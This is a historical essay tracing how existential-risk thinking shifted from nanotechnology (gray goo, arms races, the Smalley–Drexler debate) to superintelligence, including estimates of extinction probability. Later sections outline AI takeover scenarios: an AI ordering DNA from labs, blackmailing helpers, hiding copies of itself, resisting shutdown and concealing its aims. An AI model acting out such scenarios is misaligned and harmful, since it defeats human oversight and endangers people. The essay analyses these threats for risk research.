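Phoenix and Treder (2003), in *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*, proposed a partial remedy, a self-contained factory under central control that people could use widely without being able to misuse it. Drexler had suggested something similar in 1986, assemblers that make only approved products. Such controls might stop a criminal or a careless hobbyist, but they do not restrain whoever holds them, which in an arms race is a government. Drexler had warned in his book that a state with assemblers could gain a decisive military lead almost overnight, and that a state with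 both assemblers and advanced AI would no longer need its people as workers and might get rid of them.

The move from goo to arms races therefore brought back a fear that Drexler had raised from the start, and it changed what kind of risk nanotechnology seemed to be. Gray goo, if it worked, would leave no survivors, so it was plainly existential. A war fought with cheap and plentiful weapons might kill billions but still leave people to rebuild. In *Small Machines, Big Choices*, Treder and Phoenix list dangers that include global war, economic disruption and oppressive world government, and call them global catastrophic risks. A permanent dictatorship would count as existential on Bostrom's definition, but most of the others would qualify only in their most extreme forms.

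### Smalley's objection

All of this assumes that assemblers can exist. Smalley, who had won the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, a family of hollow carbon molecules, argued in *Scientific American* in September 2001 that they could not. A machine that builds with single atoms would have to control every atom near the point of reaction, so it would need many "fingers" in a very small space. The fingers would be too fat to fit because they are also made of atoms. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonds to a finger might not detach.

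Drexler answered with an open letter in 2003, and that December *Chemical & Engineering News* printed it with three further letters between them. Baum (2003) introduced the exchange in *Nanotechnology*. Drexler protested that he had never proposed such fingers. He said an assembler would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay attached to their neighbors without being held. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions in cells, and ribosomes also work without fingers, he argued.

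Smalley accepted Drexler's comparison with enzymes, which do precise chemistry, but objected that they do it in water. He argued that a machine relying on them could not make anything unstable in water, which rules out steel, copper, silicon crystals and most other materials of modern industry. It would also need a supply of fresh enzymes and some way to tell when one was damaged. If Drexler had in mind an equally precise chemistry that works without water, Smalley wrote, chemists had failed to find it for centuries, and he asked Drexler to describe it.

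Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes. They would use what he called machine-phase chemistry, in which conveyors and mechanical arms, rather than random motion in a liquid, bring molecules together. In a flask, molecules collide in every possible way, and many collisions produce something unwanted. Mechanical control prevents most of these unwanted collisions and can repeatedly press the right molecules together at the right angle. Drexler referred Smalley to his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) for the supporting calculations.

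Smalley was unconvinced. He agreed that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. The atoms in both molecules have to move along a particular path as their bonds change, and an arm that moves in only a few directions cannot guide them all. Something like an enzyme would have to surround the molecules and steer them, which returned him to his earlier point that enzymes need water. He suspected that an assembler could reliably perform only "a very, very short list" of reactions. In his last letter he described reading essays by Houston schoolchildren, many of whom were frightened of self-replicating nanobots, and told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children."

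Smalley was wrong that enzymes work only in water. Foresight Institute's *Is the Revolution Real?*, a partisan reply on Drexler's behalf, points out that chemists had known since 1984 that many enzymes work in organic solvents with little or no water, and that a few work on vapors with no liquid at all. It also describes calculations by Ralph Merkle and a colleague in which a molecular tool places a carbon atom on a diamond surface, twists and pulls away. But an enzyme that works in a dry solvent is still far from a machine that makes steel, and a calculation about one reaction does not show that a factory could perform billions of them in sequence.

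Smalley never showed that assemblers violate any law of physics. In his last letter he insisted that an assembler built on Drexler's principles could not work, partly because he had never seen a convincing argument that mechanical control could reliably carry out more than a short list of reactions. The two men disagreed about how many reactions it could manage, and whether those were enough for a machine to build a copy of itself. A short list might be enough if it covered the machine's parts, but it would not support Drexler's claim that assemblers could make almost anything. Only laboratory work could settle the question, and neither man reported any in the letters.

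Smalley and Drexler also had reasons beyond chemistry for their positions. Smalley was a leading advocate of the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the US government's research program, and according to Baum he believed that talk of dangers threatened public support for the field. Drexler wanted the government to fund a large engineering effort. The Foresight Institute complained that the program had spent billions of dollars without directly funding molecular manufacturing.

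### The fears that remained

Smalley's argument would rule out accidents, deliberate replicators and arms races, but nobody established that he was right. Around 2015, a review by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy still found little consensus on whether anyone could develop molecular manufacturing, or when. In the version GiveWell published, *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, the reviewers were also highly uncertain whether gray goo was possible, but were confident that someone would have to design it on purpose.

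Of these fears, nanotechnologists really answered only the accident. They set deliberate replicators aside as difficult and unattractive, and they had no technical answer to the arms race, which many of them considered the greater danger. People who later stopped worrying about the arms race could cite the slow progress of the research, but no demonstration that the weapons were impossible or that rivals could live with them safely. When Bostrom put nanotechnology first among the causes of sudden extinction in 2002, he was thinking mainly of deliberate misuse, which a safer factory design would not prevent.

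## How did superintelligence turn from the defence against nanotechnology into the danger?

Nanotechnologists had no good answer to a deliberate attack or an arms race. Around 2000, some transhumanists thought superintelligence could provide one if it arrived in time. Eliezer Yudkowsky was one of them, and he wanted to build it as fast as possible. He later argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone.

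### The race to beat nanotechnology

In late 1998 Yudkowsky told the Extropians' email list that he was in a hurry to build AI "primarily to beat the nanotechnologists" (quoted in a reply by another member, Billy Brown). He wrote that gray goo would arrive a few years after 2000 unless nuclear war came first. He saw no point in trying to slow nanotechnology research, because that would only put the technology in the hands of Saddam Hussein instead of Zyvex, a nanotechnology company.

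In January 1999 Yudkowsky, who was 19, argued that humanity's main hope against nanotechnology was "a quick kill via AI", because he expected every other defense to fail. He called active shields a "pipe dream" that might stop malfunctioning assemblers but would always lose to military ones. He didn't expect deterrence to work either, because nanoweapons would be more destructive than nuclear weapons, easier to develop unseen and better suited to a first strike. A nuclear power that felt threatened might therefore attack before its rival had them. He considered Mark Gubrud's paper on nanotechnology and arms races the only halfway sane analysis he had seen.

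By that November Yudkowsky had stopped worrying about gray goo, which he thought any half-sane designer could prevent. Reading about the two world wars had convinced him that armies would develop nanoweapons and use them.

Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, based a schedule on this fear. "The technology most likely to wipe out the human race is nanotechnology," he wrote, and people had to "outrace" it by reaching the Singularity first, by which he meant creating smarter-than-human intelligence. He hoped to do this with a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a human and repeatedly redesign itself.

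Yudkowsky estimated when each technology would arrive at the current rate of progress if none of the others came first. Drexler had predicted nanotechnology by 2015, but after allowing for recent breakthroughs and investment, Yudkowsky thought it had an even chance of arriving by 2010. He estimated 2020 for AI and 2040 for uploading (transferring a human mind to a computer). AI was therefore about ten years behind nanotechnology, but he thought money and effort could speed it up enough to arrive first. He considered uploading too far behind and harder to accelerate. He set a target of 2010 for the seed AI and preferred 2005. He thought he could start with about $100,000, as long as $300,000 was available to keep the project going for three years.

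In March 1999 he had given the list a similar set of dates, which a member called den Otter quoted when he replied:

| Event | Earliest date | Most realistic date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| War with nanoweapons | 2003 | Before 2015 | Has not happened |
| A seed AI becomes superintelligent | 2006 | 2020 | Did not happen by 2020 |
| A human becomes superintelligent | 2025 | 2040 | Did not happen by 2025 |

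In the same message, Yudkowsky gave humanity no more than a 30 percent chance of "making it". Humanity's survival so far doesn't refute that figure, since things with a 30 percent chance often happen. But he wanted to hurry because he thought nanotechnology was about a decade ahead of AI, and nobody had built an assembler by 2010 or by 2020. If AI was likely to come first anyway, the threat of nanoweapons was no reason to rush AI development.

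Yudkowsky also planned for nanotechnology arriving first. He wanted engineers to design survival stations in space before anyone had nanotechnology, so that some people could escape a war quickly. He thought the most effective preparation would be to design a seed AI that could run on the extremely powerful computers nanotechnology would make possible. The AI would make up for its lack of intelligence by searching far more possibilities, as the chess computer Deep Blue had done against Garry Kasparov.

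### A coin flip

Den Otter disagreed with Yudkowsky and thought superintelligence was a greater danger than nanotechnology. He wrote that nanotechnology was "fairly dumb tech in the hands of fairly dumb people", while a superintelligence would have everyone completely at its mercy. He was willing to do almost anything to delay the Singularity until he could become superintelligent himself. Yudkowsky answered the same day that, given a choice between "ravenous goo" and a superintelligence, he would take his chances with the superintelligence because it, unlike the goo, might turn out to be benevolent.

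In a passage that Brown quoted the next day, Yudkowsky called humanity's treatment by superintelligences "a fifty-fifty coinflip". But he thought the chance of a good outcome from AI was ten times as large as the chance of all other happy outcomes put together. Taken literally, that means AI would have remained the better bet until its chance of being benevolent fell from 50 percent to about 5 percent. He could therefore accept a very large danger from AI and still want it as soon as possible. This conclusion depended on his forecast of a nanotechnological war, which made the alternatives seem nearly hopeless to him.

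Yudkowsky's definition of failure also made the danger from AI easier to overlook. In the *Plan*, failure meant an event that destroyed all intelligent life in the solar system, so a superintelligence that killed every human but survived would not strictly count. He still hoped to share the Singularity with as many people as possible, and he thought a war that killed billions would probably be at least a partial failure.

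Bostrom was on the same list and took the danger from AI more seriously. In December 1998, he proposed that the builders of a superintelligence define a moral system that placed great value on human survival, and give the superintelligence a strong desire to live by it. Yudkowsky objected that a careless definition of "human" could trap people in endless lives they were forbidden to change. He also thought it would be immoral to make sure a superintelligence was kind to humans. Bostrom suggested a safeguard that would let people overrule the system by democratic decision. When Yudkowsky compared the Singularity to an enormous truck that nobody could stop, Bostrom replied that people should try to get into the driver's seat, and that this would become harder as the truck gathered speed.

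Two months later Bostrom added that an AI would have to want to follow human morality as well as understand it. Brown couldn't imagine a superintelligence caring about anything as ordinary as its supply of atoms. Bostrom answered that if a superintelligence was even slightly better off with people's atoms, everyone could die unless its makers had made sure it was ethical. Yudkowsky had therefore encountered much of the case against his plan several years before he gave it up.

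### Fourth on Bostrom's list

Given these exchanges, it is surprising how Bostrom ranked the causes of sudden extinction in 2002. His list began:

1. deliberate misuse of nanotechnology
2. nuclear war
3. the shutdown of a computer simulation in which humans are living
4. badly programmed superintelligence
5. a genetically engineered biological agent
6. accidental misuse of nanotechnology, or gray goo

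After these came unforeseen dangers, physics disasters, natural disease, asteroids and comets, and runaway global warming.

Bostrom said he had ranked the risks only "roughly" by probability. He gave no figure for any single risk, so readers cannot tell how much more likely he considered a nanotechnology disaster than one caused by superintelligence. He did say it would be misguided to put the total chance of an existential disaster below 25 percent. Uncertainty also raised the rank of some risks. He put nuclear war second partly because nobody could be sure it would not kill everyone.

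The order of the list also depends on how he divided the dangers. Nanotechnology appears on it twice, while flawed superintelligence appears once there and once in his separate list of "shrieks", which he thought had substantial probability. If he had combined the dangers from each technology, superintelligence might have ranked closer to first, or even first.

Bostrom had developed these ideas among people who expected molecular manufacturing to succeed. In April 2001 he presented an earlier version of the paper at a Foresight Institute gathering in Palo Alto. He discussed the paper with Bill Joy and thanked Freitas, Gubrud and Treder for their comments. His account of an unstable arms race followed Gubrud's, which Yudkowsky had also relied on. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's agreement that nanotechnology was the greatest danger is therefore weaker evidence than if they had reached that view independently.

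### Which should come first?

Bostrom nevertheless wanted superintelligence early. He thought that nobody could enforce a perfect ban on a technology that was profitable and easy to hide, but that people could still influence how fast technologies developed, and perhaps in what order. He proposed "differential technological development", which meant trying to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other dangers. In biology, for example, he wanted to speed up vaccines and sensors and delay biological weapons.

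He considered superintelligence especially worth promoting. It was dangerous, but people would have to face that danger at some point anyway. Once it existed, it could advise governments and greatly speed up nanotechnology research, which would shorten the interval between the first destructive replicators and the defenses against them. If nanotechnology came first, it would do little to make superintelligence safer.

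Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) put the argument more simply. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive it and then superintelligence. If superintelligence comes first, humanity has to survive only that, because superintelligence can remove the danger from nanotechnology.

This can be put in symbols. Let n be the chance that nanotechnology destroys humanity if it comes first, and s the chance that superintelligence does. The chances of survival are then

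nanotechnology first: (1 − n) × (1 − s)

superintelligence first: 1 − s

If n is 20 percent and s is 30 percent, humanity has a 56 percent chance of surviving if nanotechnology comes first and a 70 percent chance if superintelligence does. Developing superintelligence first is better whenever n is above zero and s is below 100 percent, so someone could consider it the worst risk of all and still want it first.

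The argument assumes that a superintelligence that spares humanity will also protect it, which depends on its goals. Bostrom thought its makers should make friendliness its top goal, and that it would then stay friendly because changing that goal would make it less likely to help people. But he also described how a well-meaning team might mistakenly build a machine whose top goal was to make paperclips. It would turn first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

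The argument also assumes that s is the same whenever superintelligence arrives. Suppose instead that a rushed superintelligence has a 50 percent chance of destroying humanity, and that extra years of research would cut this to 30 percent. If nanotechnology arrives during those years, with its 20 percent risk, the chance of surviving both is 56 percent, compared with 50 percent for rushing. Bostrom concluded in 2003 that people should build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", but he did not say how much delay that care would justify.

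Bostrom allowed one main exception to developing superintelligence first. Nanotechnology would make uploading much easier, so it might be better to have nanotechnology first if uploading was a safer route to superintelligence than AI. Yudkowsky had argued in January 2000 that this route would come too late, because uploading needs more advanced nanotechnology than weapons do. He also doubted that a superintelligence that began as a human would be any kinder. Bostrom himself listed a takeover by an uploaded person among the ways the future could go badly.

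Yudkowsky's fallback plan suggests another problem with developing nanotechnology before superintelligence. If nanotechnology made computers powerful enough for programmers to build a seed AI by brute force, they might build one before they understood how to control it, which would increase the danger from superintelligence. This strengthens Bostrom's case for developing superintelligence first, but only if its makers can give it good goals by the time they build it.

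### Yudkowsky changes his mind

Yudkowsky began working on that problem before he gave up the race. In 2001 the Singularity Institute published his *Creating Friendly AI*, a long technical proposal for designing a self-improving AI that would remain benevolent. Bostrom cited it when he wrote that friendliness should be a superintelligence's top goal. Yudkowsky still saw AI as a protector. According to *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025), a blog post by someone who recalls attending his first public talk, he told five listeners at a Foresight Institute conference around 2001 that the world needed a "Sysop", a superintelligence with absolute control. It would enforce safety and stop rogue AIs.

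Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, dated his change of mind to late 2002. He looked back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and concluded that they would have killed everyone, insofar as they were coherent enough to do anything. He reasoned that so few possible designs would turn out well that a builder who did not understand the problem was almost certain to miss them. He had earlier argued that it was wisest to go ahead at full speed and accept some risk of a fundamental mistake, but he now thought that only his ignorance had made the risk look acceptable. The right policy would have been to say, "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe."

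He also tried to explain why he had taken so long. He had accepted that nanotechnology could wipe out humanity, but he "still believed the Singularity was invulnerable". He had assumed that if people survived long enough to create a superintelligence, it would be too intelligent to go wrong. In a December 2004 message, Yudkowsky likewise admitted he had been wrong about the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences.

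Yudkowsky's memories of thinking benevolence inevitable are hard to reconcile with the even odds he gave it in 1999. He explained that he had allowed for failure in his arguments without ever feeling that it could really happen. This is plausible, but it rests on what he remembered six years later. The 2004 message shows that he had abandoned the old belief by then. If his account is right, he changed his mind because of an argument about how AI designs behave, not because of an advance in AI or a setback in nanotechnology.

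His new view removed the benefit of winning the race, although nanotechnology was no less dangerous than before. If s is close to 100 percent for anyone who builds a superintelligence without understanding how to control it, humanity gains almost nothing when that builder beats the nanotechnologists. Vladimir Nesov wrote in a comment on the essay that "outcompeting other risks only becomes relevant when you can provide a better outcome".

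The argument for hurrying survived, but the race was now against other AI projects. Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later cofounded DeepMind, objected in the comments that making AI safe would probably take longer than building the first powerful system. A group that solved the safety problem before it started building would therefore probably lose to one that did not, and its work would be unlikely to affect the future. Legg wanted to concentrate on making the first powerful system as safe as possible, whatever its design. Yudkowsky admitted that he too had once said careless projects would overtake careful ones, but he answered that a builder who looks at rivals and "the ticking clock" cannot see how hard the problem is. This is good advice about how to think, but it leaves open what a careful group should do if a careless one is about to finish.

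Carl Shulman, another commenter, thought it could sometimes be right to take fewer precautions in order to beat someone more reckless, but he wrote that people apply this reasoning in a biased way. Yudkowsky's 1999 plans were a good example, since he had used an alarming date for a rival technology to excuse a very large risk in the one he wanted to build. By 2025, according to *The Sysop and the Cassandra*, he was calling for a worldwide ban on superintelligence.

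### Three dangers, still side by side

In 2009, after Yudkowsky had changed his mind, Bostrom still named nanotechnology alongside biotechnology and superintelligence in *The Future of Humanity* as sources of the century's most severe existential risks. Biotechnology might produce viruses that spread and mutate as easily as influenza and kill as reliably as HIV. Molecular nanotechnology might produce weapons far more destructive than hydrogen bombs or germs. The actions of superintelligent machines could determine whether humanity had a future at all, Bostrom wrote, citing Yudkowsky. He did not rank the three here, and he added that each could also help to reduce the risks. He also warned that the alarming estimates in books on the subject might reflect a bias, because people who think the threats are severe are more likely to write about them.

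Yudkowsky thus came to see AI as a danger years before nanotechnology stopped ranking alongside it. For most of that decade a person could fear both, and the arguments for ranking superintelligence clearly above the other risks came from elsewhere.

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom returned to the question of which technology should come first. He still thought that a superintelligence could nearly eliminate the risks from asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics, for instance by settling space so that no single disaster could reach everyone. It could also reduce the risks from nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology could not reduce the risks from superintelligence. These benefits depended on the superintelligence having good goals, and most of the book is about how hard it would be to build one that did. Bostrom also now made explicit that the case for hurrying assumes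 superintelligence is equally risky whenever it comes. If people could use the extra time to make it safer, he wrote, slowing down might be better, even though some other catastrophe might happen in the meantime.

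## What arguments rank superintelligence above nanotechnology and pathogens?

People who rank superintelligence first argue mainly that it could hunt down the last survivors of a catastrophe, and that it might cause a catastrophe nobody wanted. Yudkowsky (2006) made most of the case in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter he drafted for a book that Bostrom and Cirkovic published in 2008. He repeated it at a conference in Oxford in July 2008. Bostrom developed the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), and Ord restated it in *The Precipice* (2020).

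### Three probabilities

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, calculate the chance that a danger ends humanity by multiplying three others: that it causes a catastrophe, that the catastrophe becomes global, and that nobody survives. Nobody had built an assembler or a superintelligence when these authors wrote, so a comparison also needs the chance that someone will. Combining the first two steps gives

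risk of extinction = A × C × E

where A is the chance that the technology arrives, C is the chance that it then causes a global catastrophe, and E is the chance that the catastrophe leaves no survivors.

Engineered pathogens have the highest A, since laboratories already make them. For assemblers, A depends on whether Smalley was right. Yudkowsky thought A was high for AI because nobody could control the raw materials. In his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic's book, he pointed out that computers were already in watches and dishwashers, so only knowledge was missing. His argument supports expecting AI eventually but doesn't show that it will come soon. Bostrom likewise wrote in 2014 that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being near.

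A low E can outweigh much higher values for the other two factors. Suppose, using invented figures, that a dangerous pathogen is certain to arrive, has a 20 percent chance of causing a global catastrophe, and then has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone (E). Its extinction risk is 0.2 percent. Suppose superintelligence has a 50 percent chance of arriving, the same 20 percent chance of then causing a catastrophe, and a 50 percent chance of that catastrophe leaving no survivors. Its extinction risk is 5 percent. In this example, superintelligence is half as likely as the pathogen to cause a global catastrophe but 25 times as likely to cause extinction.

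For existential risk, E should also include disasters that leave survivors with no hope of recovery. This raises the figure for AI in particular. Bostrom argued in 2014 that an unfriendly superintelligence would prevent people from replacing it or changing its goals, so humanity would get only one chance. The survivors of a plague, by contrast, could try to rebuild.

### The last survivors

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, calculated in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025) that even a pathogen with a 99.99 percent death rate would leave more than 800,000 people alive. He thought a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species.

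Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call an engineered pandemic a "vector" risk, because people carry the disease. To kill everyone, it would have to reach submarine crews, disaster shelters and isolated peoples, and a virus cannot change course to find them. The researchers call a hostile AI an "agency" risk, because it could work out how people plan to survive and act against those plans. Yudkowsky made the same point in his Oxford talk, according to Reason's *The End of Humanity* (2008). He said there would be no final battle and nowhere to hide, because the AI could find people anywhere.

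One objection is that a pathogen might not need to search for survivors. RAND's *Physical Approaches to Civilian Defense* (2025) considers a "silent" pathogen that spreads widely before anyone has symptoms, so it could reach a shelter before the occupants knew to close the door. It also considers a "saturating" pathogen that multiplies in the environment and threatens animals and plants as well as people, so it might still be outside when the occupants came out. Vermeer's team thought it was probably possible to design a combination of pathogens that would kill nearly everyone it infected, and that the main obstacle to killing everyone was that some communities would isolate themselves.

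An AI would face the same obstacle. Even if it knew where the last islanders lived, it would need machines that could get there. Vermeer concluded that an AI would have to keep operating without human support, because society would collapse before the last people died. E is therefore high only for an AI that controls a largely automated economy, or can quickly build one.

AI's ability to search for survivors ranks it above most pathogens but not above gray goo, since replicators that consumed the whole biosphere would kill everyone without having to find them. Nanotechnology ranks lower on the other two factors, because nobody knows whether such replicators are possible and specialists thought few people would want to build them. According to Reason, Treder and Phoenix talked at the Oxford conference not about gray goo but about arms races and other dangers that would usually leave survivors.

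### Malice and mistakes

Few people would knowingly press a button that would destroy the world, so Yudkowsky was more worried about a button that people confidently believed would do something else. An extinction-level plague would probably need a designer with the skill to make it and the wish to kill everyone, and a nanotechnological war would need at least one government willing to fight. An AI catastrophe might need only developers who wanted a useful product and were wrong about what they had built. If so, C is higher for AI because a catastrophe would not require someone who is both capable and malicious.

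This argument depends on a mistake being deadly, and Bostrom's 2014 book supported that with two claims. The "orthogonality thesis" is that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal, so it would not necessarily become kind as it became more intelligent. The "instrumental convergence thesis" is that machines with very different goals would still have similar reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. A machine could kill people without hating them because, as Yudkowsky wrote in his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic, "you are made out of atoms that it can use for something else".

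Yudkowsky still thought that few possible AI designs would turn out well, and wrote that any two might be less alike than a person and a petunia. But developers select and test designs rather than choosing them at random, and they can train a machine on human examples, so the share of possible minds that are kind is weak evidence about the minds people will build. Yudkowsky expected developers to combine methods without understanding why they worked, and then to assume that the result was friendly. Whether testing would expose that error is central to the dispute. He thought it might not, because people would get no second try.

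Vermeer objected that none of the extinction scenarios he studied could happen by accident. In Scientific American he listed four things an AI would need:

- an objective of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that could do it, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to carry on without people

This does not refute Yudkowsky, because the two men had different accidents in mind. A machine might deliberately kill people to stop them from interfering with its goals, even though its makers never intended it to. Vermeer accepted that someone might unintentionally create an AI with all four features. But his list does show that a badly chosen goal is not enough, which lowers C.

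An engineered pathogen might need someone malicious to make and release it, but that also protects humanity less than it appears to. If one person in 100 million wanted to kill everyone, there would be about 80 such people in the world. Humanity has been safe from them largely because they could not make the weapon, and that protection weakens as engineering pathogens becomes cheaper and easier.

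### How a computer program could kill everyone

Yudkowsky had to explain how a program with no body could harm anyone. He estimated that physics would allow a mind to run a million times as fast as a human brain, so that it did a year's thinking every 31 seconds. Such a mind would look for equally fast tools, and he suggested in Bostrom and Cirkovic how it might get them:

1. It learns to predict how proteins fold, well enough to design its own.
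2. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make them to order.
3. It pays, blackmails or tricks someone into mixing the vials that arrive.
4. The proteins form a crude molecular machine, which builds better machines until the AI has molecular manufacturing.

He imagined that this could take about a week. The AI could then rearrange the solar system before anyone could resist.

This scenario uses Drexler's assembler. If Smalley was right that nobody can build one, an AI can't either. And if assemblers are possible, they are dangerous in human hands too, so the scenario doesn't clearly show that AI is the greater threat. Yudkowsky warned that every added detail makes a story less probable, though people tend to find detailed stories more convincing. The first step has become more realistic. AlphaFold 3, an AI system from Google DeepMind, can predict how proteins interact with DNA and other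 molecules, as 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* notes. But predicting how a protein behaves is much easier than designing a machine that makes more machines.

Yudkowsky's answer was that there "may be other ways". In *The Precipice*, Ord described some that required no nanotechnology. An AI could hide copies of itself on computers around the world, steal money, and bribe or blackmail people into working for it. Human criminals had already done all of these things. Vermeer also looked at physical means. He ruled out ordinary climate change and nuclear weapons, because even all 12,000 or so warheads would probably leave survivors. But he thought that a few hundred megatons of much more powerful greenhouse gases, less than the weight of plastic that people produce each year, could make the Earth uninhabitable.

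AI therefore does not need assemblers to be deadly, but these other methods are slower and easier to notice than Yudkowsky's. They also require more human cooperation and control over more equipment. Removing nanotechnology from the scenario makes it more physically plausible but also gives people more time to stop it.

The case for ranking pathogens first is stronger if the AI's weapon is a disease. A terrorist has to make an engineered virus and release it. For an AI to kill everyone the same way, someone must first build a sufficiently capable AI, and it must have the wrong goals and escape control, each of which lowers the probability. An AI can still be the greater risk, but only if its skill at designing the virus and finding survivors raises C and E by more than these extra steps lower the total.

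Nobody could use past cases to calculate the risk from AI. Yudkowsky admitted that AI was harder to discuss than any other risk in the book, because it had neither the accident statistics available for asteroids nor the well-tested models available for physics experiments. He thought this made it "more worrisome, not less". But ignorance is as good a reason to doubt people who are confident that the risk is large as people who are confident that it is tiny.

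### Intelligence as the source of other dangers

Yudkowsky argued that many people underestimate AI because the word "intelligence" makes them think of a professor rather than of humans compared with mice. They may think a gun beats any intellect, forgetting that it took intelligence to invent guns. Bostrom had made a similar point in 2003, calling superintelligence the most important invention anyone would ever make because it would do the research in every other field.

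80,000 Hours later put the idea in economic terms. Progress has always depended on human labor, and AI could replace it with workers that are fast and easy to copy. Estimates of how many copies of an AI engineer could run at once range from thousands to hundreds of millions. Such a workforce might develop assemblers or new pathogens decades early, which would raise A for both. Molecular manufacturing could also help bring about AI by providing very powerful computers, but it would not do the research itself.

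On this view, AI contains the other two dangers because an AI could use either of them, but this does not prove that AI is the greater risk. Suppose pathogens have a 3 percent chance of ending humanity, with 1 percentage point from germs designed by an AI and 2 from germs people design alone. Counting the first group as AI risk moves 1 percentage point from pathogens to AI and leaves the total unchanged. AI risk must be at least as large as the part of pathogen risk that comes through AI, but it could still be smaller than the part that comes from people alone.

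AI could increase the risk from engineered pathogens without being superintelligent. A system that is good only at biology could help a terrorist, and Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, conclude that existing models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. This danger still requires a malicious person, so it is a reason for concern about AI but doesn't support the claim that AI would kill by default.

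Like Bostrom, Yudkowsky argued that superintelligence could reduce the other dangers but not the other way round. "Success mitigates lots of risks," he said at Oxford, according to Reason. "Failure kills you immediately." The claim that success would reduce other risks does not change A, C or E for AI, but it is a reason to work on AI first, even for someone who thinks another danger is more likely to end humanity.

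The second half of the argument, that success against other risks would not help with AI, is too strong. If an AI's best weapon is a virus, defenses against viruses also protect against AI. Vermeer recommended better pandemic surveillance, fewer nuclear weapons and limits on the most powerful greenhouse gases partly for this reason. A laboratory that refused suspicious DNA orders would block the second step of Yudkowsky's scenario. Yudkowsky expected the AI to choose another path whenever one was blocked. That is a serious problem if the AI is vastly more intelligent than people, but a weaker AI might have no other path left. Much of the disagreement depends on how far and how fast AI can improve.

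### If AI improves slowly

In Bostrom and Cirkovic's edited volume, Yudkowsky compared an AI's self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in the reactor led to an average of 1.0006 more, and the reaction doubled in intensity every two minutes. With an average of 0.9994, it would have died out. Yudkowsky argued that an AI might similarly improve slowly for years and then take off once each improvement led, on average, to slightly more than one other.

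Bostrom gave this idea a formula in 2014:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how much effort each improvement takes. If the AI does the work itself, optimization power grows with its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance also falls as 1/I, the rate of improvement grows roughly as I². In Bostrom's example, intelligence doubles after 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months, and would be infinite after 18.

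The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the evidence is against falling recalcitrance. Bostrom had supported the idea by supposing that AI systems doubled in capacity every 18 months with constant effort, roughly in line with the history of computer chips. But between 1971 and 2014, the research needed for each doubling of chip capacity rose eighteenfold, because good ideas became harder to find. Intelligence has also grown more slowly than hardware. The number of transistors on the best chips grew 33 million times in 50 years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains. Bottlenecks also limit progress. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest stays the same, the whole process is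 only ten times as fast.

These objections are strong against anything like Bostrom's 18-month curve, but weaker against a smaller jump that would still be dangerous. Chips kept improving despite falling returns because companies spent far more on research, and AI researchers that can copy themselves could also greatly increase research effort. Later work leaves room for such a jump. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published by Forethought, finds that growth toward infinity requires the time for each round of improvement to shrink rapidly toward zero, but faster-than-exponential growth does not. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable, but considers it credible that self-improvement could quickly change an AI's abilities enough to affect safety.

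Several arguments for ranking AI first do not depend on fast self-improvement. A machine can have the wrong goals even if people develop it slowly, and any sufficiently capable adversary could look for survivors of an attack. AI could also lead to new weapons by speeding up ordinary research. However, Yudkowsky's claims that there would be no final battle and no second try depend heavily on AI improving quickly. If it improves over decades, people can learn from smaller failures, as they have with other technologies.

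Thorstad identifies three further problems for anyone who drops the assumption of rapid growth. Slower growth would make it harder for a single AI to take over the world, because rivals and governments would have time to react. If the AI had only ordinary powers, such as hacking, money and persuasion, anyone claiming that it could cause extinction would have to show how, since even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon probably could not. If the danger is far in the future, today's safety research may not apply to the machines that eventually pose it.

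The last of these is about when dangerous AI arrives, not how fast it improves itself, and human researchers could build it soon by ordinary means. The first two are more serious, but slow progress also has a disadvantage. 80,000 Hours argues that AI systems would be more likely to overpower people if people had already given them crucial roles in the economy. A program that improved over twenty years might already control the factories, laboratories and human helpers that one that became superintelligent in a week would still have to acquire.

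## How have estimates of extinction risk changed since 2008?

In July 2008, people at a conference in Oxford put the chance that superintelligent AI would end humanity by 2100 at 5 percent, and gave nanotech weapons the same figure. In 2022, participants in a large forecasting tournament rated AI a much more likely cause of extinction than nuclear war or disease. The organizers did not ask about nanotechnology. The published figures don't clearly show that estimates for AI rose, because almost every estimate came from different people answering a different question.

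### The Oxford survey of 2008

*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the answers to an informal questionnaire at the Oxford conference where Yudkowsky, Treder and Phoenix spoke. Participants gave their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. The table shows the median answers, and its last column is the median for extinction divided by the median for a billion deaths.

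| Danger | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction | Extinction ÷ 1 billion dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotech weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% | 100% |
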